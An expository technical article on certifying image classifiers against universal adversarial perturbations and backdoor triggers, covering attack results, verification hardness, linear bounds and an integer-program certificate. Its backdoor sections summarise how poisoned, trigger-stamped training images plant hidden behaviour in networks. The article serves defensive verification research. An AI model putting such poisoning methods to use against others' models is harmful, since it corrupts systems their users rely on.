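# Certifying neural networks against universal adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers

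## Universal perturbations, backdoor triggers and robustness certificates

An image classifier, now usually a neural network, assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the picture can make the network output a wrong label. Most research on this weakness concerns changes computed separately for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors when added to many different pictures. An attacker can compute one for a trained network, or can manipulate the training so that the network responds to a pattern chosen in advance, called a backdoor trigger. Certification means proving how many inputs a network still classifies correctly, whatever perturbation of a given size the attacker picks.

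### Scores, margins and the size of a perturbation

For an input x, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers, the scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x), and outputs the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class and j a wrong one, the margin between them is

m_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x).

The classifier classifies x correctly when all K − 1 margins are positive. Suppose a picture of a cat gets the scores 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and −1.0 for "ship". The margins are 1.5 and 5.1, and an attacker succeeds by pushing either below zero.

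The network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, so a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 of them. A perturbation δ is another list of the same length, and the attacked input is x + δ, where x is the original image. To keep the change small, researchers usually require every entry of δ to be at most ε in absolute value. The set of all such δ is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255. Image files store intensities from 0 to 255, which software rescales to run from 0 to 1, so this radius lets each intensity rise or fall by at most 8 levels. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values can change by the full 8 levels at once, each in either direction.

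### Universal adversarial perturbations

Earlier attacks solved a new optimisation problem for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one vector can do for most natural images. In the notation used here, their definition asks for a δ of size at most ε such that, for an image x drawn at random,

Pr[ label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) ] ≥ 1 − ρ,

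where 1 − ρ is the fooling rate the attacker wants. The definition counts changed labels, including changes on images that the network had wrong to begin with, so a fooling rate is not quite the same thing as an error rate.

Their algorithm starts from δ = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current δ doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that moves x + δ into another class, adds it to δ, and moves the sum back to the nearest point of the ball. It makes further passes until the fooling rate on the training images is high enough.

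With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10 intensity levels, the resulting vectors changed the labels of 93.7% of the 50,000 validation images for the network VGG-F, 84.0% for ResNet-152 and 78.9% for GoogLeNet. The computation used none of these validation images. A vector computed for VGG-19 also changed the labels of more than half of the images for each of the five other networks tested.

On the network CaffeNet, a universal perturbation fooled 85% of images, while a random vector of the same Euclidean length fooled only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to the geometry of the class boundaries. For many images, they computed the shortest path to the nearest boundary and found that the directions of these paths were concentrated in a small number of dimensions. If the boundaries near different images have similar orientations, a single perturbation can push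 many images across them. A random vector taken from the 100 leading dimensions fooled nearly 38% of new images.

The attack also works on newer networks. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, ran a genetic algorithm for 64 generations to find a pattern. It cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9%, and that of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 58.2%. Their search penalises the pattern's overall norm but sets no small cap on each pixel, so these results do not apply directly to a ball of radius 8/255. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, computed universal perturbations for data other than images, including loan, network-traffic and medical records. The altered records must still obey rules such as a plausible ratio of debt to income. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal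 Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes perturbations learned on a substitute model and then used against models that the attacker cannot inspect.

### Backdoor triggers

A backdoored network behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and checks it by measuring accuracy on held-out data. The malicious trainer copies some of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, gives them labels of the trainer's choice, and trains the network on the originals and the copies together.

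In their experiments on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small group of them, in the bottom right corner. In one variant, the attacker wanted the network to misclassify every digit i as i + 1, which it did on more than 99% of the triggered images. Its average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor, so the user would not have detected the backdoor by checking accuracy. With traffic signs, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs, depending on the sticker's design.

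A trigger can also spread thinly over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a pattern k into an image x by the rule

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x,

with a small blend ratio α, so that people would hardly notice the pattern. Their attacker knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data and can only slip in some images of his own. In a face-recognition data set of around 600,000 images, 115 poisoned ones were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, meaning that the network assigned more than 80% of the triggered faces to the person the attacker had chosen.

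After training, universal perturbations and backdoor triggers work the same way, in that one pattern applied to many inputs makes the network give wrong outputs. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi et al., 2023) therefore treats them together, and its certificate doesn't require knowing how the network was trained. The two attacks match exactly only when the trigger adds the same small δ to every input. This excludes the bright-pixel trigger, whose change is too large, and strict blending, whose change α(k − x) varies with x.

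A universal adversarial perturbation exploits a weakness left by honest training, and the attacker has to search for a pattern that works. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the pattern first and modifies the network to respond to it. An honestly trained network should then hardly react to the trigger, a condition that Wang and Zhao (2025) include in their formal account of backdoors in *BackWeak*. They argue that many published triggers fail this condition because they are strong enough to mislead clean networks as well. Their own triggers are nearly invisible and have almost no effect on a clean network, yet fine-tuning at a very small learning rate was enough to plant them. This is important for certification because a small ℓ∞ ball can contain only faint triggers.

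### Why a failed attack proves little

The obvious way to check a network is to attack it, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found by doing so that VGG-F was still vulnerable to new universal perturbations after being trained on known ones. They trained the network further on images carrying perturbations from a pool of ten, then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network. It fooled the network on 76.2% of the validation images, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of training, the rate rose to 80.0%.

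A successful attack demonstrates a weakness, but an attack can also miss a weakness that exists, because the space to search is vast. At ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image can change by any whole number of levels from −8 to 8, which gives 17^3,072 possible patterns, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Accuracy under the strongest known attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, which may be far lower.

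A robustness certificate is a proof that some statement about the network's outputs holds for every δ in the ball. A per-sample certificate proves that one input keeps its correct class under every such δ, including the worst one for that particular input. A shared-perturbation certificate proves a lower bound on the accuracy over a set of inputs when any single δ in the ball is applied to all of them.

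### Exact verification and its cost

A verifier is a program that produces such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it can prove every true one given enough time. A verifier must be sound, because an unsound certificate gives no more assurance than a failed attack, but it need not be complete. The survey *SoK* (2020) classifies verification methods first by whether they are complete.

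Complete verification is hard because of the activation functions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, then applies a nonlinear function to z, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is linear if z keeps the same sign over the whole ball, since it then outputs z when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. A neuron is undecided if z is positive for some δ in the ball and negative for others. A verifier can split the problem into one case with the neuron on and one with it off, and once every neuron is fixed, it can solve each case by linear programming. But n undecided neurons give up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 10⁹⁰ for n = 300.

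Clever bookkeeping cannot remove this obstacle in general, as far as anyone knows. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave a proof that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They translate formulas of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of logic, into networks. For variables with values 0 or 1, the clause "q₁ or q₂ or q₃" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

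which equals 1 if at least one of the variables is 1, and 0 otherwise. Finding an input that drives all the clause outputs to 1 amounts to solving the formula, so a fast verifier for all networks would be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and no such solver is known. The original proof had flaws. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired them and showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single layer. All this applies to the ball around one input, before a second input enters the picture.

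The same question can be put to a general-purpose solver. A mixed integer linear program (MILP) asks for the minimum or maximum of a linear function under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can find the exact optimum, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of whole-number variables. To express h = ReLU(z) in this form, one adds a variable t that is 0 or 1 and a very large constant M, and requires

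z ≤ h ≤ z + M(1 − t) and 0 ≤ h ≤ M·t.

Setting t = 1 forces h = z, and t = 0 forces h = 0. Every undecided neuron costs one whole-number variable.

Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm postpones splitting neurons for as long as possible. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls this promising in practice, though the algorithm's worst-case running time is still exponential. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one input on a network with 300 neurons. Tool builders still compete on speed and scale, most recently at the event described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

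### Linear bounds

Zhang and colleagues give up completeness to gain speed. Their method, CROWN, leaves undecided neurons unsplit and encloses each one between two straight lines. Suppose that z lies between l < 0 and u > 0 for every δ in the ball. Then

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope a from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. For the lower line CROWN takes a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, the choice that leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU.

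A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to follow the whole procedure. Take the input x = (0.5, 0.5) and the radius ε = 0.1, and let the hidden neurons compute

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.9 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The correct class has the score ReLU(z₁) + 0.25 and the only wrong class has the score ReLU(z₂), so the margin is

m = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 0.25.

At the unperturbed input, z₁ = 0.1 and z₂ = 0, so the margin is 0.35. Adding δ gives z₁ = 0.1 + δ₁ + δ₂ and z₂ = δ₁ − δ₂. As δ₁ and δ₂ range from −0.1 to 0.1, z₁ ranges from −0.1 to 0.3 and z₂ from −0.2 to 0.2, so both neurons are undecided.

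The aim is a line below the margin. ReLU(z₁) enters with a plus sign and needs its lower line. Here u = 0.3 exceeds |l| = 0.1, so the slope is 1 and ReLU(z₁) ≥ 0.1 + δ₁ + δ₂. ReLU(z₂) enters with a minus sign and needs its upper line, which has slope 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so that ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.5(δ₁ − δ₂) + 0.1. Putting both into the margin gives

m ≥ (0.1 + δ₁ + δ₂) − (0.5δ₁ − 0.5δ₂ + 0.1) + 0.25 = 0.5δ₁ + 1.5δ₂ + 0.25.

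This has the form margin ≥ a·δ + b, where a is now the coefficient vector (0.5, 1.5) and b = 0.25. The inequality holds for every δ in the ball.

The worst δ for a linear function sets each coordinate to the end of its range that lowers the sum. Coordinate i then contributes −ε|aᵢ|, so the minimum over the ball is b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the example, this minimum is 0.25 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.05. Since it is positive, no perturbation within radius 0.1 can make the network misclassify this input.

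The true minimum of the margin is 0.15, reached for instance at δ = (0.1, −0.1), so the bound from the two lines is 0.10 too low. Changing the lower line's slope from 1 to 0.5 raises the proven minimum to 0.10. This shows that the relaxation with the smallest area does not always give the best final bound. If the constant in the correct class's score is 0.15 instead of 0.25, the true minimum is 0.05 and the input is still safe, but the proven minimum drops to −0.05, or to exactly 0 with the better slope. No slope between 0 and 1 yields a certificate. The method is still sound, but it is incomplete because it can fail to certify a safe input.

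In a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output. Replacing the last hidden layer's ReLUs with lines gives a bound that is linear in the outputs of the layer before. Those outputs also come from ReLUs, so the same step is repeated back to the input, using the lower line where the accumulated coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. The procedure needs the limits l and u for each neuron in advance, and the same method computes them layer by layer, starting from the first. For m layers of n neurons, the computation grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

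The faster methods still certified only small radii. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, CROWN certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00169, which was 26% larger than that of the earlier method Fast-Lin. The usual test radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) is some eighteen times larger than CROWN's average.

With more than two classes, a verifier computes a separate linear bound for each wrong class j, with coefficients a_j and constant b_j. An input receives a per-sample certificate when b_j − ε‖a_j‖₁ > 0 for every j. The share of test inputs that receive one is the per-sample certified accuracy. This is a lower bound on accuracy under any universal perturbation, but often a loose one, because the minimisation is over a separate δ for each input.

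## Why certifying each input separately understates robustness

Two inputs and a perturbation consisting of a single number are enough to show how far per-sample certified accuracy can fall below the truth. Suppose there are only two classes, so that each input has one margin, and let the margins of the inputs x₁ and x₂ be

m₁(δ) = 0.5 + δ and m₂(δ) = 0.5 − δ, with |δ| ≤ 1.

At δ = 0 the network classifies both inputs correctly. An attacker can make it misclassify x₁ with δ = −1, which lowers the margin of x₁ to −0.5, and x₂ with δ = 1. Neither input can be certified separately, so the per-sample certified accuracy is 0 of 2.

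An attacker who must use the same δ on both inputs can do less damage. Input x₁ fails only when δ ≤ −0.5 and x₂ only when δ ≥ 0.5, so no δ makes both fail (the two margins always add up to 1, so at least one is positive). The true worst-case accuracy is therefore 1 of 2. Because the margins are exactly linear, linear bounds on them are exact, and the whole shortfall in certified accuracy comes from certifying each input separately.

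### Averaging minima and minimising an average

For n inputs, let cᵢ(δ) be 1 if the network classifies xᵢ + δ correctly and 0 otherwise. The worst accuracy under a universal perturbation, which Zeng and colleagues set out to bound, is

min_δ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ(δ).

A perfect per-sample verifier computes (1/n) Σᵢ min_δ cᵢ(δ) instead, with the minimum inside the sum.

This second quantity is never larger than the first. For any fixed δ, each cᵢ(δ) is at least the minimum of cᵢ, so the average of the cᵢ(δ) is at least the average of the minima. This holds for every δ, including the one that minimizes the average.

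The order of averaging and maximising also distinguishes standard robust training from training against universal perturbations. Xu and Singh (2024) point out in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* that standard training minimises the average of each input's worst loss, while universal training has to minimise the worst average loss that a single perturbation can cause. The universal problem is harder to optimise because it can't be split into a separate maximisation for each input, as the standard one can.

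A practical verifier has linear bounds to work with, not the margins themselves. Let ĉᵢ(δ) be 1 if all the linear bounds for input i are positive at δ, and 0 otherwise. Since a positive bound guarantees a positive margin, ĉᵢ(δ) ≤ cᵢ(δ). For any perturbation δ′ that an attack has found in the ball, this gives

(1/n) Σᵢ min_δ ĉᵢ(δ) ≤ min_δ (1/n) Σᵢ ĉᵢ(δ) ≤ min_δ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ(δ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ(δ′).

Per-sample certified accuracy is at most the ideal shared-perturbation certified accuracy from the same linear bounds. That ideal accuracy is at most the true worst-case accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under any attack found. "Ideal" here means minimising exactly over δ, which takes an integer program.

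Accounting for the fact that all inputs share one perturbation can substantially increase the share that can be certified. For a small convolutional network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, Zeng and colleagues certified 40.7% of images at radius 8/255 when they treated each image separately, and 52.0% when they required the images to share the perturbation.

### Failure sets and their overlap

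The size of the gap depends on where in the ball each input fails. An input's failure set contains every δ in the ball that makes the network misclassify that input. In the example, the failure sets are the intervals from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. Zeng and colleagues define the complementary set, which contains the perturbations that cannot fool the network on a given input, and a smaller subset that the linear bounds prove harmless. A verifier therefore works with an enlarged failure set, which contains every δ in the ball that the bounds do not prove harmless.

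An input's per-sample robustness depends only on whether its failure set is empty. Suppose B of the n inputs have non-empty failure sets, and let κ be the largest number of these sets that share a single point of the ball. Then the per-sample accuracy is 1 − B/n, the worst accuracy under a shared perturbation is 1 − κ/n, and the gap between them is (B − κ)/n.

If all the non-empty failure sets have a point in common, κ equals B and there is no gap. This happens in the example if x₂ also has margin 0.5 + δ. The perturbation δ = −1 then breaks both inputs, so the per-sample figure of 0 is exact.

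If all n inputs are breakable but no two failure sets overlap, the per-sample accuracy is 0 and the true worst accuracy is (n − 1)/n. Linear margins are enough to produce this for large n. Let δ have d coordinates, each between −1 and 1, and let s be a corner of the ball, that is, a list of d signs, each +1 or −1. Give each corner its own input, with the margin

m(δ) = (d − 0.5) − s·δ.

That input fails only if s·δ ≥ d − 0.5. Each of the d terms in s·δ is at most 1, so every term must be at least 0.5, which forces each coordinate of δ to have the same sign as the corresponding entry of s. A given δ can therefore match only one corner. The construction gives the two inputs of the example when d = 1 and 1,024 inputs when d = 10. Each of these 1,024 inputs can be broken individually, but a shared perturbation can break only one of them. Per-sample certification would therefore report 0% robustness,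 although the true robustness to a shared perturbation is 99.9%.

Trained networks lie between these extremes, and some lie close to full overlap. The vector that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-F must lie in the failure sets of most validation images, which leaves little for a joint analysis to recover at that radius. Loose bounds can also make failure sets appear to overlap more than they do. On the largest MNIST network that Zeng and colleagues trained without a defence, both certified accuracies were 0% at radius 8/255. The linear bounds therefore failed to certify any image in the batch at some single δ, although the network may still have classified some of those images correctly.

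Xu and Singh define a range of problems between per-sample and universal certification. They call a perturbation k-common if at least k inputs fail under it. The attacker may choose a separate δ for each input, as in per-sample certification, but only from the k-common perturbations. For k = 1 this is the per-sample problem. They prove that raising k progressively tightens the bound on the universal loss, and that the bound remains valid as long as k does not exceed the number of inputs that fail under the worst universal perturbation.

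If we add a third input x₃ with margin 0.8 − δ to the example, any δ ≥ 0.8 breaks both x₂ and x₃, so the true worst accuracy is 1 of 3. With k = 1, all three inputs are breakable and the bound is 0. With k = 2, the attacker may use only δ ≥ 0.8, where x₁ is safe, so the bound becomes 1 of 3, which is exact. For a real network, nobody knows the right k in advance, because finding it would require either computing and intersecting the failure sets or finding the worst perturbation itself.

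A certificate for a single input still holds when the same perturbation is applied to every input. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, use this to save work by certifying inputs one by one and then analysing only the remaining ones jointly. They prove that leaving the certified inputs out of the joint analysis loses no precision.

### Certificates that record only a radius

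A joint analysis can exploit disjoint failure sets only if the certificates contain some information about direction. Many certificates give only a radius within which the prediction is safe. In the two-input example, both radii are 0.5, so neither certificate applies at δ = 1, and combining them still certifies 0 of 2 inputs. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same holds whenever every certificate is a ball around the unperturbed input. Any perturbation of the maximum size then defeats every certificate that any allowed perturbation could defeat, so the joint figure equals the separate one. A linear bound a·δ + b avoids the problem because the signs of the coefficients in a show which way the margin falls.

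The same inequality appears in models that make many predictions from one input, such as a graph neural network that labels every node of a citation network. Certifying the nodes separately lets the attacker alter the graph differently for each node. The certificate in *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) allows only one altered graph for all nodes, and it raised the average number of certifiable feature changes on the citation data set Citeseer from 7 to 351. Most of that improvement does not carry over to universal perturbations. Each node's label depends only on its neighbourhood, so an attacker with a limited number of changes has to divide them among neighbourhoods, whereas a universal perturbation affects every image at full strength.

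### The k-UAP problem as a relational property

The k-UAP problem (for universal adversarial perturbation) asks for the worst accuracy on k given inputs under one shared perturbation. Banerjee and Singh state it as a pair of conditions, one on the inputs and one on the outputs of k runs of the same network. Let x₁, …, x_k be the original inputs and x*₁, …, x*_k the perturbed ones. The input condition requires

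‖x*ᵢ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every i, and x*ᵢ − x*ⱼ = xᵢ − xⱼ for every pair i < j,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. The equation for pairs rearranges to x*ᵢ − xᵢ = x*ⱼ − xⱼ, which means that all the inputs have moved by the same δ.

For the output condition, let μ(δ) be the number of the k perturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. The worst-case count is the minimum of μ(δ) over the ball, and dividing it by k gives the worst-case accuracy. To prove that this count is at least r, a verifier must show that at least r of the k outputs are correct whenever the input condition holds.

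The value of r determines whether the link between the inputs has any effect. With r = k, all outputs must be correct for every δ, so the problem splits into k per-sample problems and the equation for pairs has no effect. With r = 1, the claim is that no single perturbation breaks all k inputs, which can be true even if each input can be broken on its own. In the two-input example, the claim holds for r = 1 and fails for r = 2.

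Properties that link several runs of a program, called hyperproperties, were studied before they were applied to neural networks. Proving them is called relational verification. *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the example of determinism, which requires any two runs on the same input to agree. The classic technique is self-composition, which joins copies of a program into one larger program so that ordinary tools for single runs apply. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies this to a network f by building a network that takes a pair (x, x′) and returns (f(x), f(x′)). This construction can express global robustness, which requires that any two inputs within ε of each other produce outputs that differ by no more than a fixed tolerance. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) verify global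 robustness for networks used in control systems, among others, in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*.

For the k-UAP problem, the composite network has k copies, which receive x₁ + δ, …, x_k + δ. Banerjee and Singh note that an earlier verifier by Khedr and Shoukry built such a network but then treated the copies as independent, which loses the constraint that they share the same δ. Encoding all the copies exactly as a mixed integer linear program keeps this constraint, but the number of integer variables grows with the number of copies. For a network with 1,000 ReLUs and a batch of 50 inputs, the program could need 50,000 of them.

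### Why a complete per-sample verifier does not help

Even a complete per-sample verifier cannot determine the worst-case accuracy under a shared perturbation δ. If two inputs have margins 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ, it reports that both are breakable, and it reports the same if both have margin 0.5 + δ. But the worst accuracy under a shared δ is 1 of 2 for the first pair and 0 of 2 for the second. Since the verifier's results are the same for both pairs, the only accuracy they can guarantee is 0.

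The verifier may also return a harmful δ for each input, which can then be tested on the other inputs. Finding that x₂ is still classified correctly under δ = −1, and x₁ under δ = 1, rules out only those two points of the ball. Proving that no single δ harms both inputs requires an argument that covers every point in the ball.

Tight per-sample bounds can nevertheless beat a joint analysis built on loose ones. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, compared verifiers on batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images at radius 1/255, using a small, normally trained network. The per-sample verifier α,β-CROWN, which splits undecided neurons into cases, certified 62.2% on average. The shared-perturbation method of Zeng and colleagues, which does not split neurons, certified 45.4%. On this network, loose bounds reduced the certified percentage more than treating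 the images separately did. This doesn't contradict the chain of inequalities, because its first step compares two certificates built from the same linear bounds.

### Reading a string of digits

The same input condition can be used to answer other questions about a batch. Banerjee and Singh consider a network that reads a string of k binary digits, one image per digit, through a faulty device that distorts every image in the same way. The Hamming distance between the true string and the string read is the number of misread digits, k − μ(δ), so its largest possible value is k minus the smallest value of μ(δ). Certifying the digits separately gives too high a bound on this distance, for the same reason that it gives too low a bound on accuracy. For decimal digits, one can instead bound the difference between the true number and the number read. The output condition then has to weight errors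 by position, since misreading the first digit of 901 matters more than misreading the last.

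## Certifying a batch of inputs with linear bounds and an integer program

A solver can exactly compute the ideal shared-perturbation certified accuracy if the batch is small. Zeng and colleagues built the first certificate designed for universal perturbations this way. Their method computes linear bounds on the margins of every input in the batch, then uses an integer program to find the single δ at which these bounds fail on the most inputs.

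Written out in terms of margins, the worst-case accuracy they set out to bound from below is

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ min over j ≠ yᵢ of m_ij(δ) > 0 ],

where m_ij(δ) is the margin of xᵢ + δ between its correct class yᵢ and the wrong class j, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An input counts only if the smallest of its K − 1 margins is positive.

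### Keeping the perturbation as a variable

Verifiers for single inputs usually express their linear bounds in terms of the perturbed input u = x + δ. For the two-neuron network of the first section, the bound on the margin would then read 0.5u₁ + 1.5u₂ − 0.75. This form is no use for a batch, because xᵢ + δ is a different vector for every input and the bounds have no unknown in common. Substituting u = x + δ with x = (0.5, 0.5) turns the bound into 0.5δ₁ + 1.5δ₂ + 0.25, where only δ is unknown. In general, ã·(x + δ) + b̃ becomes a·δ + b with

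a = ã and b = ã·x + b̃.

Zeng and colleagues get the bounds in this form directly from auto_LiRPA, a library that propagates linear bounds through any network written as a graph of operations. They specify δ as the perturbed quantity and x as a constant.

The substitution does not make any bound tighter. The improvement comes from leaving out the step that usually follows, in which a per-sample verifier replaces a·δ + b with its minimum b − ε‖a‖₁. That step picks a separate worst δ for each input and throws away the direction. Without it, the verifier still has n(K − 1) linear functions of one shared vector:

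L_ij(δ) = a_ij·δ + b_ij.

### The integer program

The remaining task is to find the δ in the ball for which the fewest inputs have all their L_ij(δ) positive. Zeng and colleagues give each input i a variable qᵢ, which is 1 if the bounds prove the input correct at δ and 0 otherwise. They also give it a variable s_ij for each wrong class j, which is 1 for the class with the lowest bound, the "hardest" class, and 0 for the others. With τ standing for a constant larger than any value the bounds can take, they minimise (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ over the ball, subject to three conditions for every input i:

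Σⱼ s_ij = 1,

s_ij·L_ij(δ) − τ(1 − s_ij) ≤ L_ik(δ) for all wrong classes j and k,

−τ(1 − qᵢ) ≤ Σⱼ s_ij·L_ij(δ) ≤ τ·qᵢ.

The equation marks exactly one class. If j is the marked class, the next line reduces to L_ij(δ) ≤ L_ik(δ) for every k, so no other class has a smaller bound. For an unmarked class it reduces to −τ ≤ L_ik(δ), which always holds. The sum in the last line therefore equals the smallest bound. Setting qᵢ = 1 requires that bound to be at least 0, and setting qᵢ = 0 requires it to be at most 0. At exactly 0 both values are possible, and the minimisation sets qᵢ = 0, so the input counts as uncertified.

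Zeng and colleagues prove that the optimum of this program equals the minimum of the original problem with the margins replaced by their linear bounds. To show that the optimum is no higher, they take the worst δ for the linear bounds and fill in the matching values of q and s, which satisfy all the conditions. The optimum is also no lower, because the conditions force each qᵢ in an optimal solution to agree with the sign of the lowest bound. Any shortfall from the true worst-case accuracy therefore comes from the linear bounds, not the integer program.

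As printed, the program is not quite a mixed integer linear program, because it multiplies the unknown s_ij by L_ij(δ), which contains the unknown δ. This is easy to repair. A new variable p can stand for the product s·L if it satisfies

−τs ≤ p ≤ τs and L − τ(1 − s) ≤ p ≤ L + τ(1 − s).

For s = 1 these inequalities force p = L, and for s = 0 they force p = 0.

An equivalent program avoids the products altogether. It does not need to identify the hardest class, because one failed bound is enough to leave an input uncertified. Let s_ij = 1 now mean that the bound for class j fails at δ, and minimise Σᵢ qᵢ subject to

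a_ij·δ + b_ij ≤ τ(1 − s_ij) for every wrong class j, and Σⱼ s_ij ≥ 1 − qᵢ.

Suppose δ is fixed. If some bound of input i is zero or negative, the solver can set the corresponding s_ij to 1, which allows qᵢ = 0. If all the bounds are positive, s_ij = 1 would violate the first condition for every j, so every s_ij is 0 and qᵢ must be 1. The smallest possible Σᵢ qᵢ is therefore the number of inputs certified at δ. A sufficient choice for τ is the largest value that any bound reaches in the ball, which is the largest b_ij + ε‖a_ij‖₁.

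### The two-input example as an integer program

The inputs of the previous section had the margins 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ with |δ| ≤ 1. There is one wrong class, so each input needs one s. The largest value of either margin is 1.5, and the program is to minimise q₁ + q₂ subject to

0.5 + δ ≤ 1.5(1 − s₁), 0.5 − δ ≤ 1.5(1 − s₂), s₁ ≥ 1 − q₁, s₂ ≥ 1 − q₂.

A total of 0 would require both s₁ and s₂ to be 1. The first two conditions would then require δ ≤ −0.5 and δ ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. A total of 1 is possible with δ = −1, s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0. The certified accuracy is therefore 1 of 2, which is the true worst case.

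With 100 inputs and ten classes, each input can be left alone or attacked through one of nine wrong classes. That makes 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, too many for a solver to try. Solvers rule out most of them by relaxation, which lets the 0–1 variables take any value between 0 and 1 and leaves a linear program that is much easier to solve. In the example, the relaxed conditions limit s₁ + s₂ to 4/3, so q₁ + q₂ is at least 2/3. With the variables restricted to 0 and 1 again, q₁ + q₂ is a whole number, so it must be at least 1, which completes the proof without splitting into cases. A needlessly large τ weakens the bound. With τ = 10, the relaxation shows only that q₁ + q₂ is at least 0.1.

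In larger batches the relaxation usually leaves a gap, so the solver has to fix some variables and solve the relaxed problem again for each case. If it runs out of time, the lower bound it has proved so far is still a valid certificate. The best δ found so far doesn't certify robustness, since a more damaging one may exist, but it can serve as an attack on the real network.

More wrong classes make an attack easier. If the first input has a second wrong class with margin 0.9 − δ, it fails when δ ≤ −0.5 or δ ≥ 0.9, so its failure set has two pieces. Any δ ≥ 0.9 then makes both inputs fail, the first through its new class and the second through its only wrong class, and the optimum drops to 0 of 2. The program needs the variables s_ij because the solver has to check each piece.

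### The size of the program

The program in the paper has n variables qᵢ and n(K − 1) variables s_ij, for a total of nK. A batch of 100 inputs with ten classes therefore needs 1,000 integer variables, regardless of the size of the network. The shorter version needs only 900, because qᵢ is automatically 0 or 1 when the s_ij are integers.

Encoding every neuron exactly would require far more integer variables. One of the networks that Zeng and colleagues certify, ResNet-2B, is a small residual network for CIFAR-10, meaning that some of its connections skip layers. It has 6,244 ReLUs, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). If all of them were undecided for each of 100 images, the exact encoding would need 624,400 integer variables. The smaller program is faster but less precise than the exact encoding because its linear bounds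 are loose.

The number of integer variables still grows with the number of classes, so a batch of 100 images from a data set with 1,000 classes would need 100,000. Zeng and colleagues name the linear bounds as another limit, since their method always needs at least as much computation as the propagation it starts from, and they leave networks for ImageNet as an open problem. Formal analysis still uses networks of the same modest size. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with ResNet-2B on CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 verification competition, each problem concerns a single image, and the two residual networks, carried over from 2022, have 17 and 19 convolutional layers.

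### How much the shared perturbation gains

Zeng and colleagues compared their certificate with per-sample certification by auto_LiRPA on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used 100 random images from each data set and averaged over three runs with different random seeds. The MNIST networks Conv-small and Conv-4-layer have two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. They differ only in padding, which gives Conv-4-layer a slightly larger hidden layer. Conv-big has four convolutional and three fully connected layers.

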